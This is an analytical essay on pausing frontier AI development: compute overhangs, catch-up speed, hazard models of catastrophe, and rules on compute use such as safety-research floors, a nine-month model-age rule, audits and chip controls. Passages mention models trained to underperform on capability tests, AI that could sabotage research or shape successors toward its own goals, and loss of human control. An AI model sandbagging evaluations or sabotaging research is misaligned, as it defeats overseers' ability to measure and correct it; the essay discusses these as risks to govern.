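Slightly more than half of the delay from a 24-month pause remains after catch-up, compared with 44% for a 12-month pause, but progress after the longer pause is much faster, with the developer completing the whole takeoff period in 6.5 months. Catching up can recover at most 18 months, however long the pause, because takeoff would have taken 18 months without one.

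How far a developer can catch up after a pause depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. A developer has little time to benefit from its extra compute if takeoff is short. During a long takeoff, compute grows so much that a year of research at the beginning is only a small part of the total. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts of takeoff length have medians of 9 to 18 months but allow for much longer takeoffs.

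Both simple pictures are extreme cases of the formula. If compute does not grow, the developer resumes at its old speed and the full delay remains. If research capacity grows extremely fast, a short pause at the start leaves almost no delay by the end. Gan's values fall between these extremes, and a slower supply of chips would preserve more of the delay.

Some of the model's simplifications make catch-up look too fast. In the model, the developer returns to full speed on the day the pause ends, with no restart problems, no lost staff and no minimum time for a training run. It also learns just as much despite going a year without building AI models. Other simplifications make catch-up look too slow. The developer still gives half of its compute to research, although it could shift chips away from serving customers. If it gave research 90%, 3.0 months of the delay would remain instead of 5.2.

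The model also starts at a point that AI had not clearly reached by late 2026. Until AI can do most research, people have to do it, and more chips do not produce more experienced researchers. Catch-up would probably be slower after a pause at that stage than after a pause during the takeoff period, though the model cannot show how much slower.

### How much speed extra compute buys

Nobody has measured ε, and forecasters disagree about it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an analysis of the AI Futures Project's proposed international deal, reports that the AI Futures Project estimates every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The project's own notes for further work on *Plan A* give a slightly higher best guess, that ten times less compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to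 8 times. Gan's assumption of 3.2 times lies just below that range.

A given speed-up converts into ε by taking its base-10 logarithm. Putting the results into the catch-up formula gives the following for a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period:

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | ε | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (Gan) | 0.50 | 5.2 months |
| 5 times (reported by Forethought) | 0.70 | 4.0 months |
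| 6 times (AI Futures Project's best guess) | 0.78 | 3.6 months |
| 8 times (top of its range) | 0.90 | 3.1 months |

The comparison is rough, because the AI Futures Project estimates the speed of a whole intelligence explosion while ε describes research speed at a given moment. For a pause of this length, the disagreement has a limited effect, since between three and five months of the delay remain in every row. It matters far more when the overhang is large. A hundred times the compute would make research 10 times as fast on Gan's assumption, 25 times as fast at the rate Forethought reports, and 36 times as fast on the AI Futures Project's best guess. Forethought uses numbers of this size to work out what might happen if an international pause collapsed after several years.

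One reason to expect ε to be above one half is that AI systems that do research would run on chips. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models that include this effect, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. In both, how fast software becomes more efficient depends on the compute used to run these systems, the compute used for their experiments, and the share of research tasks that AI can do. The models then multiply software efficiency by the compute in a training run to get "effective compute", a measure of how much the run can achieve.

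When a pause ends, extra chips would speed up the search for better methods and allow a larger training run immediately. Gan's equation includes only the first effect, because in it compute changes how fast capability rises but never makes it jump. A developer that began a much larger run on the first day could see a sudden gain a few months later, when the run finished. The 5.2-month figure may therefore understate how much lost progress a developer could make up early on.

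The search for better methods can speed up more if it doesn't need large amounts of compute. Optimists about software argue that millions of AI systems working as researchers could make progress without more chips, by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Sceptics reply that both human and AI researchers must test their ideas in real training runs, and that the number and size of those runs limit how fast they progress.

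If compute tightly limits AI progress, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is less likely. But a stock of unused chips would remove that limit once a pause ended and developers were free to use them. Forethought notes that stored compute could therefore create a fast explosion that would not otherwise have happened. If compute is less of a limit, AI researchers could move quickly even without the extra chips, so a pause would add less to their speed.

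Research from late 2025 gave some support to the view that compute is a tight bottleneck on AI progress. The researchers observed that compute and AI capability had both grown at steady exponential rates. If new methods come from experiments, and the compute for experiments grows in step with total compute, then compute drives progress from new methods as well as from scale. In that case, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The researchers also compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose steadily with training compute in both, and in a similar way.

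That comparison supports the link between training compute and capability, but not the disputed link between experimental compute and new methods. The second link is hard to test with past data because developers expanded their compute and their research staff at the same time. The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about ε comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

### Better methods waiting for use

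Gan assumes that the developer stops all capability research. Under a cap on large training runs, researchers could still add to the algorithmic overhang through small experiments.

AI Impacts doubts that developers would find better methods any faster than before. People who build larger training runs cannot easily switch to inventing algorithms, and developers were presumably already looking for good algorithms as hard as they could. But research at the ordinary pace would still add a good deal. If the stock of compute grows fourfold over a year of a cap, as in Gan's model, and methods become 3.5 times as efficient, the first large training run after the cap could have 14 times the effective compute of the last one before it. If small experiments delivered only half of the usual progress in methods, measured in orders of magnitude, the figure would be about 7.5 times.

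Small experiments may well deliver less than usual. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements work, or become the best choice, only in large models. Researchers could not reliably find or check these under a cap, so they would have to discover them after it ended, when they would also have far more compute to search with. These improvements would add little to the first jump but could keep progress fast for longer afterwards.

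The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a stock of unused methods could shorten the delay. Suppose that during a 12-month cap at the start of the takeoff period, researchers make as much usable progress as they would have in the first six months at full speed. When the cap ends, they have that much less progress left to make, and they make the rest with more than twice the original research capacity. The takeoff period then ends at about month 21.3, and the surviving delay falls from 5.2 months to 3.3, even with Gan's low value for ε.

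How fast AI development could catch up after a pause depends largely on how ready the methods are. A developer with a complete, published method could start at once, while one with only a promising idea from a small experiment would still have to adapt it to a large model, which can take months and may fail. Under the AI Futures Project's international plan, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A developer who broke the agreement would therefore not have to discover the banned techniques, and Forethought warns that it could put all of them into use almost immediately.

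## Is a faster catch-up more dangerous than no slowdown?

A pause delays dangerous AI systems, but developers then approach them faster than they otherwise would have. Under Gan's assumptions, a year's pause at the start of the takeoff period delays its end by 5.2 months, and developers cover in about 11 months what would have taken 18. Opponents of pausing think the harm from this faster progress could outweigh the benefit of the delay.

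### The case that a pause backfires

The main argument is that a surge would leave safety researchers less time with models close to being dangerous, which may have problems that don't show up in weaker models. If AI would reach the danger point in eight equal steps over four years without a pause, researchers would have six months with each new generation of models. If a pause took up the first three years and developers took all eight steps in the fourth, researchers would still have four years in total, but only six or seven weeks with each new generation.

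*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists a massive overhang among more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. Society would also have had no chance to adapt to weaker AI systems first. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and governments can no longer control them.

The jump could be large. At the growth rates given earlier, a three-year cap that stopped only large training runs would leave developers with about 36 times the chips, and with methods up to 43 times as efficient. Together, these would give them up to roughly 1,500 times the effective compute. One online critic of pausing estimated 32,000 times by assuming faster growth in chips and efficiency and adding an eightfold rise in spending.

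A cap might also change what kind of AI developers build. If they cannot train larger language models, they might build better agents out of existing ones. People can partly follow the written reasoning of such agents, so this would make a pause safer. Developers might instead turn to designs that need less compute and are harder to understand, which would make a pause more dangerous. There is little evidence about which is more likely.

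### Weighing the delay against the surge

Defenders of pausing reply that a pause directly delays AI progress, while the overhang is a side effect that undoes some of that delay. A side effect can outweigh a direct effect, but anyone who claims this one does has to show that the catch-up would be nearly complete and very fast. A two-year pause also helps a lot if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive next year, but much less if it is 20 years away.

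A surge can take away only the time researchers would otherwise have had with advanced models. Many people who value that time highly also expect it to be short, perhaps a year or two even without a pause. A surge would deprive researchers of much of it only if developers used up the whole overhang in a few months.

In Gan's equations, which are only a rough guide, AI at full speed takes 15.1 months to cover the lower half of the capability scale and 2.9 months to cover the upper half. After a 12-month pause at the start, it covers the upper half in 2.1 months. Researchers therefore lose three or four weeks with the more capable models but gain about six months with the weaker ones, after subtracting the time lost to faster progress. The pause is a bad trade only if researchers learn more than about seven times as much in a month with the stronger models as in a month with the weaker ones.

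With a longer pause, they would lose more of the later stage, but never more than the 2.9 months that stage would have lasted. The loss could be much greater if AI would otherwise have spent years in that stage. It could also be greater if a very large first training run produced a sudden jump, which Gan's equations leave out.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Counting research time leaves out the danger people face during the research, which has two sources. State hazard accumulates with each month a model exists, because a model in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time. Step hazard accumulates with each gain in capability, because developers don't yet know how a stronger model will behave. Gan compares them to the dangers of mountaineering, where a climber takes a risk with every day spent at high altitude and with every stretch climbed.

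The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this distinction to ask whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely. They add up the danger at each level of technology instead of at each date. In the notation of Gan's model, the sum for AI is

H = ∫ h(F) / v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is capability, v is the speed at which it rises, h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of 0.10 gives a probability of 9.5%, and one of 1.386 gives 75%.

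Speed affects only the state-hazard term. If AI moves through a level twice as fast, the world spends half as long exposed to models of that level. Step hazard stays the same, because developers take the same steps either way. A permanent halt would avoid the step hazard of all later models, but a temporary slowdown only postpones it. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

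That conclusion covers technology as a whole, and its limits matter for AI. In the 2024 version, speed helps only if technology eventually brings the danger down towards zero. Otherwise a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed. Everything that affects safety also has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows in proportion to technology, while safety measures that don't depend on technology reduce it over time. Civilisation has some chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but if it grows with the 1.5th power, the safety measures never catch up and a catastrophe is certain. AI would resemble this case if capabilities sped up while laws, institutions and safety methods developed at their usual pace.

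### A pause in which safety research achieves nothing

Gan uses the same accounting to test a pause under the worst assumption for its supporters, that safety research produces no useful knowledge. A pause then has no direct benefit, so only its effect on speed matters.

The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan assumes that state hazard and step hazard each contribute half of the danger, and that three quarters of the total danger comes in the upper half of the capability scale. These numbers are judgments, and many people put the overall risk far lower. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%.

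A 12-month pause at the start changes the cumulative hazard as follows:

| Source of danger | Full speed | 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.028 |
| State hazard during development | 0.693 | 0.492 |
| Step hazard | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total cumulative hazard | 1.386 | 1.213 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 70.3% |

The year-long pause adds little risk because the first model in the takeoff period is fairly safe, with a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month. Faster progress after the pause reduces the accumulated state hazard by 0.201, about seven times what the pause added, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. Without the compute overhang that built up during the pause, the extra year would only have increased the risk.

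The pause removes about an eighth of the cumulative hazard whatever its starting level, so a developer facing a 10% risk would reduce it to about 8.8%.

Starting the pause later can reverse this result. A later pause reduces state hazard afterwards by roughly as much as an early one, but it adds far more risk while it lasts, because it holds AI at a more dangerous level for the whole 12 months. The two effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. With a start at month 15, Gan's equations give a probability of about 83%. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, an early pause lowers the probability by only 2.3 percentage points, and the break-even start moves to month 30.

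The benefit also depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous per month, the risk would depend only on total time, and a pause at the start would raise it because it makes the takeoff period 5.2 months longer.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because a very capable AI that people still control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued, hurrying would achieve much less, because the months saved would become extra months with the most dangerous system.

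### When speed itself is dangerous

In Gan's model, step hazard per month is proportional to the speed of progress. Doubling the speed doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months, so the total danger for a given gain in capability stays the same. The model leaves out the possibility that a rushed step is more dangerous than a careful one, which is what people who worry about an overhang fear most.

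Suppose a certain gain in capability normally takes ten months and carries a step hazard of 0.01 a month, or 0.10 in total. At double speed, the gain takes five months. If step hazard is proportional to speed, it rises to 0.02 a month and the total stays at 0.10. If it is proportional to the square of speed, it rises to 0.04 a month and the total doubles to 0.20.

In general, if step hazard per month is c·v², where c is a constant, a gain of one unit takes 1/v months and carries a total hazard of

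c·v² × 1/v = c·v

The faster developers make the gain, the more dangerous it is.

Gan's result for an early pause reverses if step hazard is the same as before at full speed but rises with the square of speed. After a 12-month pause, developers move twice as fast as they otherwise would have at the bottom of the capability scale and about 1.35 times as fast at the top. The extra speed adds 0.287 of step hazard, more than the 0.173 that the pause removed overall in the original version, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78%. The pause increases the risk whenever step hazard rises faster than roughly the 1.6th power of speed.

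In a passage from their newer text, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that running risky experiments sooner doesn't change their total danger if each one is equally risky at any pace. Faster growth does increase that danger if the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that each further increase in pace adds more danger than the one before.

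There are good reasons to expect this in AI. If evaluators need six weeks to test a model and developers finish a new one every four, some models go untested or developers act on incomplete results. Evaluators may also find a warning sign in one model too late to change the next. But a company with more compute could avoid some of these delays by running more tests at once. No one has measured how step hazard changes with speed, so Gan's early-pause result cannot show that a surge is safe.

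### Early and late pauses

Once safety research does achieve something, a pause has a direct benefit. Gan first works out the value of a month's delay for a developer that resumes at its old pace, which leaves out any catch-up:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model people live with while they wait. Without a pause, a month of research at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3%, so m is about 0.086. At the start of the takeoff period, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a month's delay avoids far more danger than it adds.

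The value of a pause falls as AI advances, because less danger lies ahead and the current model is more dangerous to keep. It turns negative at month 15.9. If developers move the compute freed by the pause to safety research, its value is higher and stays positive until month 16.7.

Bostrom argues for pausing late. Before artificial general intelligence exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once developers have a system that is ready to deploy, researchers can examine it directly and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom assumes that this brings weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, before the research slows again. In many of his scenarios, the best pause starts when the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is best to speed up development beforehand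 so that this productive period comes sooner.

Gan tests a milder version of this idea. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, but earlier knowledge stays fully useful, a developer should still pause at the start. If half of the knowledge also becomes obsolete during the takeoff, the best time to pause is month 9.2. Even with both effects favouring a later pause, waiting until then rather than pausing at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

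Much of the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous an advanced system is during a pause. Bostrom's late pause comes before developers deploy the system widely, so most people should have little exposure to it. Gan assumes the current AI system is in use throughout, and its state hazard becomes very high near the end. A late pause is much more attractive if developers can study a system without letting it affect the outside world. The attack on Hugging Face shows that companies cannot assume they can do this.

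Bostrom also counts the cost of delay differently. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If advanced AI could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would lengthen expected lives as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 0.97

On this measure, long delays do a lot of harm. Bostrom notes that they can be worthwhile for someone who also cares about future generations, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from existing. A reader commenting on the online version, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, objects that the calculation also leaves out people's own preferences. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, and the reader thinks patients should have a say in whether and when to have it.

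### Whether anyone uses the time

The value of a pause depends heavily on what happens to the compute it frees. Gan compares a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety with one that gives all compute to customers. In both cases compute keeps growing and the developer catches up afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each pause takes off the 75% probability of catastrophe when it starts at its best date:

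| Productivity of safety research | Freed compute goes to safety | All compute goes to customers |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Gan's main value | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| Half | 35.0 | 8.2 |
| Gan's main value | 54.8 | 12.3 |
| One and a half times | 65.5 | 16.7 |

At Gan's main value, the pause for safety research leaves a 20% probability of catastrophe. If the developer returned to its original pace afterwards instead of catching up, the probability would be about 15%. Part of that gap comes from slightly different start dates, so catching up reduces the pause's very large benefit by at most about five percentage points. The comparison assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, and the reduction would be larger if rushed steps were more dangerous than that.

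Gan's main value for the productivity of safety research rests on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which thinks that strict government limits on each company's risk could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats such limits as equivalent to a 12-month pause and works backwards to the productivity that would produce that reduction. No one has directly measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the reduction is very small, the outcome would again depend mostly on timing and speed.

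Even productive safety research reduces risk only if institutions act on it. Bostrom warns that a pause could lead companies to fill in forms instead of reducing risks. If it exempted national security, work could shift to military programmes with less public oversight. Pausing too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to support a later pause. By then, on Gan's figures, holding AI at a dangerous level for a year could do more harm than good unless safety research made rapid progress.

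Bostrom also models a pause with no fixed length. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another 20%, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and keep waiting after repeated failures. This works only if the people in charge are willing and able to follow the test results, even when a rival is close behind.

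## Can rules on how companies use their compute avoid the problem?

A government can slow AI development without restricting the supply of chips by limiting how companies use them. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several such rules for the United States. It would start with a pause in which all compute serves customers. It would then either require minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, or ban companies from using recent models for AI research. Eventually it would like to limit the risk each company creates. The group calls its proposals tentative and drew them up in about a week.

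Chips keep accumulating under all of these rules, so none of them reduces the compute that companies will have when the rule ends. The rules differ in how much progress they allow in the meantime and in how suddenly research speeds up afterwards.

### A pause with all compute serving customers

Under the pause, companies could use their compute only to run finished models for outside customers, and any chips they couldn't use this way would have to stand idle. They could not train models or run experiments, so frontier models would stop improving. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation and keep in place until it has rules that allow some training.

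Auditors would have a simple test, since any training at all would break the rule. They would find it harder to check that the external customers are really external. A developer could pay another company to produce training data with the developer's models and then take the data back. It could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

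The group names two other weaknesses. Companies might generate training data early and store it, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models with less compute. Both would add to the advantage from the reserve of chips. If compute doubles every six months, a company comes out of a 12-month pause with four times as much. If each chip could also do nearly twice as much inference, in line with Epoch AI's recent figures for AI agents, the company could run about seven times as many AI researchers as before the pause.

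This kind of pause also leaves safety researchers without compute, which in Gan's model removes most of the pause's benefit. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety during the pause, but regulators would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second proposal sets two compute floors: companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for external customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for capability research. This would be a large change for a company like Anthropic, where paid and free customer use made up at most about a third of computing costs in the first half of 2026.

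Requiring publication is meant to solve the problem of telling safety research from capability research. Most research is a mixture of the two, and companies know far more about it than regulators do. If a company has to publish everything it does with its safety compute, it funds all of any capability research it does there but shares the benefits with its competitors. It therefore has little reason to cheat, and auditors mainly need to check that it has published its code and results.

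However, safety researchers may avoid working with the company's best code and algorithms, because publication would reveal them. Their results might then be less relevant to the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used it all for capabilities. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold sensitive details. The government would raise the floor to 25% once the system produced useful safety work without too much capability progress.

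Auditors would also have to check the customer share for false customers, as in a pause. The group thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice if penalties were harsh enough. The government would also measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the floors if progress was too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

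To project the effect, the group assumes that safety research contributes as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute would. It finds that floors gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time is worth more later. Gan gives numbers for a similar rule, with 25% of compute for safety and 7.7% for capability research. Gan chose the second figure so that no level of capability would arrive more than 12 months late. Normally, half of compute goes to capability research, so the rule slows research at a given date and level of capability by a factor of

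M = (50 / 7.7)^(1/2) ≈ 2.5

The takeoff period doesn't become 2.5 times as long, because compute keeps growing. With research capacity doubling every 12 months, as in Gan's other calculations, the end date t satisfies

2^(t/12) − 1 = M × (2^(18/12) − 1)

This gives t = 30, so the takeoff period lasts 30 months instead of 18. Almost all of the extra time comes early. By the same equations, the developer covers the lower half of the capability scale in 26.2 months instead of 15.1, and the upper half in 3.8 months instead of 2.9.

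If the government lifted these floors and the company returned to its usual 50%, its research compute would rise about 6.5-fold, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. Research would immediately become about 2.5 times as fast, or more than four times as fast on the AI Futures Project's best guess about the value of extra compute. The company wouldn't need to buy or build anything, because the chips would already be in its data centres, used for customers and safety research. Nearly half of the added compute would come from safety research, whose share would fall from 25% back to 5% just as capabilities began to rise faster.

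Gan keeps the floors in place until the takeoff period ends, so the surge never happens. If the government instead lifts them after 12 months, the developer has made only as much progress as it would have made in 5.7 months at full speed, so it is 6.3 months behind. It then completes the takeoff period in another 9.4 months, rather than the 18 it would have needed with the floors still in place. It finishes at month 21.4, and the delay shrinks to 3.4 months.

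### Percentages and fixed amounts

A floor set as a percentage does not limit the amount of research compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a constant share of a growing stock is a growing amount. If compute doubles every six months, a company limited to using 7.7% of its compute for research has as much research compute after 16 months as it had before the rule, and almost five times as much after 30 months.

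A company could also buy more chips to make up for the smaller share left for capability research. For every chip it added to that research, it would need about 12 more for customers and safety. That might still be profitable while customers want more than developers can supply, and a company could cut its prices to attract more customers. Gan compares this with fuel standards that limit emissions per unit of energy, which can lead producers to expand their output. This response is the worst for the overhang, because every extra chip would be available for research when the floors ended.

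A fixed limit on research compute removes that incentive, since extra chips don't allow any extra research. But the gap between permitted and available compute widens for as long as the supply grows. The table below compares rules that each last 24 months. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, that companies use half of it for research before and after the rule, and that they don't change their purchases in response. Research compute is shown as a multiple of its level before the rule.

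| Rule | Research compute on the last day | Research compute after the rule ends | Sudden increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | 0 | 16 | from nothing to 16 |
| Floors that leave 7.7% for research | 2.5 | 16 | 6.5-fold |
| Research compute fixed at its starting amount | 1 | 16 | 16-fold |
| Only models at least nine months old may do research | 16 | 16 | none |

Companies end up with the same amount of compute in every row. Floors create a large gap on the first day, but it doesn't widen, because research grows along with everything else. A fixed limit creates no gap at first, but its gap exceeds that of the floors after 16 months and keeps growing. From then on, a fixed limit slows AI more than floors do, for the same reason that it leaves a larger reserve.

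Most proposed fixed limits apply to single training runs rather than all research. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible first ceiling. Companies could still run unlimited experiments below the ceiling, and experiments take up most research compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 improvements in training methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among improvements that took substantial compute, the amount doubled every year. Barnett nevertheless concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation much.

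Better methods make any fixed ceiling weaker over time, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it regularly. The panel could lower the ceiling whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models. If methods became 3.5 times as efficient each year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations would have to fall to about 8 × 10²³ after two years to keep models at the same level. Lowering the ceiling to keep it effective would also make it more dangerous to remove. If the stock of chips grew 11-fold in those two years, the ratio of available to permitted compute would grow about 130-fold, or 2.1 orders of magnitude.

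For safety research, a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of the total as a company's compute grows. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, 20% of today's amount is only about 1% of the total two years later. Combining a minimum percentage for safety with a fixed limit on capability research would avoid both problems, but it would still leave the growing reserve in the third row of the table.

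### A ban on using recent models for research

The AI Futures Project's third proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. It would not restrict compute, and companies could still train new models and sell them immediately. As AI takes over more of the research, the rule would slow progress by making companies rely on weaker models to do it.

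Auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was carrying out or assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. Ideally, the group would allow newer models to help with testing, monitoring and safety research, but companies could disguise capability research as one of these. The group would drop these exceptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

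One reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised two more problems. It is hard to say when training ends, and a company that kept adjusting an old model might claim that training had ended long ago. The rule could also let capabilities build up without real-world feedback on whether the newest models are safe to use in research. Sales to the public would provide some feedback, but customers use models for different work.

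The group sees several advantages. The rule delays when a company starts relying on AI that could sabotage its research or shape the next model to serve the AI's own goals. The public also gets each model before the company's researchers can use it for AI research. The faster AI is improving, the bigger the difference between today's model and one from nine months ago, so the rule slows progress most in a fast takeoff. People who doubt a fast takeoff will happen might accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect.

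Compared with floors, the AI Futures Project's projections show faster progress while AI is weak and slower progress once it is strong. Putting a nine-month lag into Gan's equations gives the same pattern:

| Rule | Lower half of the capability scale | Upper half | Whole takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18 months |
| Floors that leave 7.7% for research | 26.2 months | 3.8 months | 30 months |
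| Nine-month rule | 19.6 months | 6.0 months | 25.6 months |

The nine-month rule adds less time overall, but it doubles the time spent with the more capable models. People who think safety research is most productive at that stage should therefore prefer it.

The rule doesn't build up a reserve of chips, because capability research keeps its usual share of compute throughout. It builds up a reserve of stronger AI researchers. When the rule ends, a company can replace its nine-month-old research models with its newest ones, which it has already trained and may already be selling. In Gan's equations, research becomes ten times as fast over the takeoff period for the same amount of compute, so the change multiplies research speed by

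10^(F_new − F_old)

where F_new and F_old are the capabilities of the newest model and the one the rule allows, on the scale from 0 to 1. If the government lifts the rule at month 18, these are 0.42 and 0.13, and research speeds up 1.9 times. At month 24, they are 0.83 and 0.30, and it speeds up 3.4 times. The surge from lifting floors is about the same size whenever it comes, but the surge from lifting the nine-month rule is largest when AI is most dangerous.

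A government could reduce that surge by shortening the lag from nine months to eight, then seven, and so on. It could also combine the rule with a floor for published safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests. This would make an exception for safety easier to enforce, because auditors could allow safety research with newer models only on the compute whose results the company publishes.

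### What the rules do to the risk of catastrophe

Gan tests floors and a model-age rule in the scenario described earlier. That scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments and gives full-speed development a 75% chance of causing catastrophe. To compare the rules fairly, Gan sets each so that it delays no level of capability by more than 12 months. This requires a lag of 21 months, so the rule tested below is much stricter than the one the AI Futures Project proposed.

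If safety research achieves nothing, floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the model-age rule raises it by 16.8. In Gan's model, slower progress gives every AI model more time to cause harm without making each gain in capability any safer. Floors add most of that time while AI is fairly safe, whereas the model-age rule adds more of it near the end, when each month is far more dangerous. With a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, the increases are 1.7 points for floors and 14.5 for the model-age rule.

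Under the same assumption, a pause at the start of the takeoff period had the opposite effect, because developers resumed with more compute and rushed through the dangerous levels. Floors that stay in place prevent that rush. Whether this is good depends on whether rushing is dangerous in itself, and Gan's model assumes it isn't.

The results are very different when safety research works. In the main scenario, floors reduce the probability of catastrophe by 59 points and the model-age rule reduces it by only 7. Gan also tries nine other sets of assumptions about safety research. In some, the research is less productive. In others, it improves as AI improves, and in one, half of what researchers learn becomes useless as capabilities rise. Across all ten sets, floors lower the probability by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the model-age rule ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point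 reduction.

Much of the difference comes from safety research's share of compute, which the floors raise from 5% to 25% and the model-age rule leaves at 5%. Gan also tests a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing capability research or creating a reserve. This rule lowers the probability by 29 points in the main scenario, about half as much as the floors do.

The benefit of floors still depends on safety research being productive enough, though in this model they lower the risk by 15 percentage points even when research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario. At a hundredth of that productivity, they raise the probability of catastrophe to about 80%. The figures also assume that companies obey the rule, that it lasts through the whole takeoff period, and that nobody else is racing. In Gan's model of two countries, a model-age rule in one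 can increase global risk if the other continues at full speed.

### Tying chips to a permitted use

A rule on use works only if someone can find out how companies are using their chips. The size of the reserve also depends on how quickly developers could switch the chips back to frontier research.

The AI Futures Project would rely mainly on embedded auditors, outsiders with the same access to a company's systems as its own employees. This is the most mature method, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has already had employee-level access at Anthropic. AI systems could help with the auditing, and they would keep the company's secrets safer because the human auditors could erase the systems' memories afterwards. Auditors can see how a company uses its chips but don't alter the chips, so the company could move all of its compute back to research as soon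 as the law allowed, or sooner if it was willing to break the law.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that METR's access is voluntary, and that a company could withdraw it once an audit threatened to restrict its training. Another replied that bank examiners have a legal right of access and can arrive unannounced. A law giving AI auditors the same right could take time to pass. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down, but one reader doubted that any existing law allows this and expected a new one to take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

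Software can provide additional evidence. Some chips have a protected area that can certify which program they are running. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the calculation. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would find these methods hard to defeat without physically tampering with their own data centres, which it considers unlikely. Governments might be more willing to tamper, so an international agreement would need controls on the hardware.

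Other methods act on the chips or the data centres around them. The estimates of readiness for the first, second and last rows below come from Al Ramiah and colleagues and date from June 2025:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness | How to lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences that let a chip do a set number of calculations | Under a year of research; existing chips need only a software update | Owners may forge licences or tamper with the software | Issue new licences |
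| Limits on how many chips can work together | Under a year of research | Companies can spread training over separate groups of chips | Change cables or settings, unless the limit is built into the chip |
| Modifications that allow only inference | Still in development | Inference can itself produce training data | Undo the modifications |
| Secure processors that count calculations and stop the chip at a limit | Several years of research | Companies can split one large run into many small ones | Authorise a higher limit |

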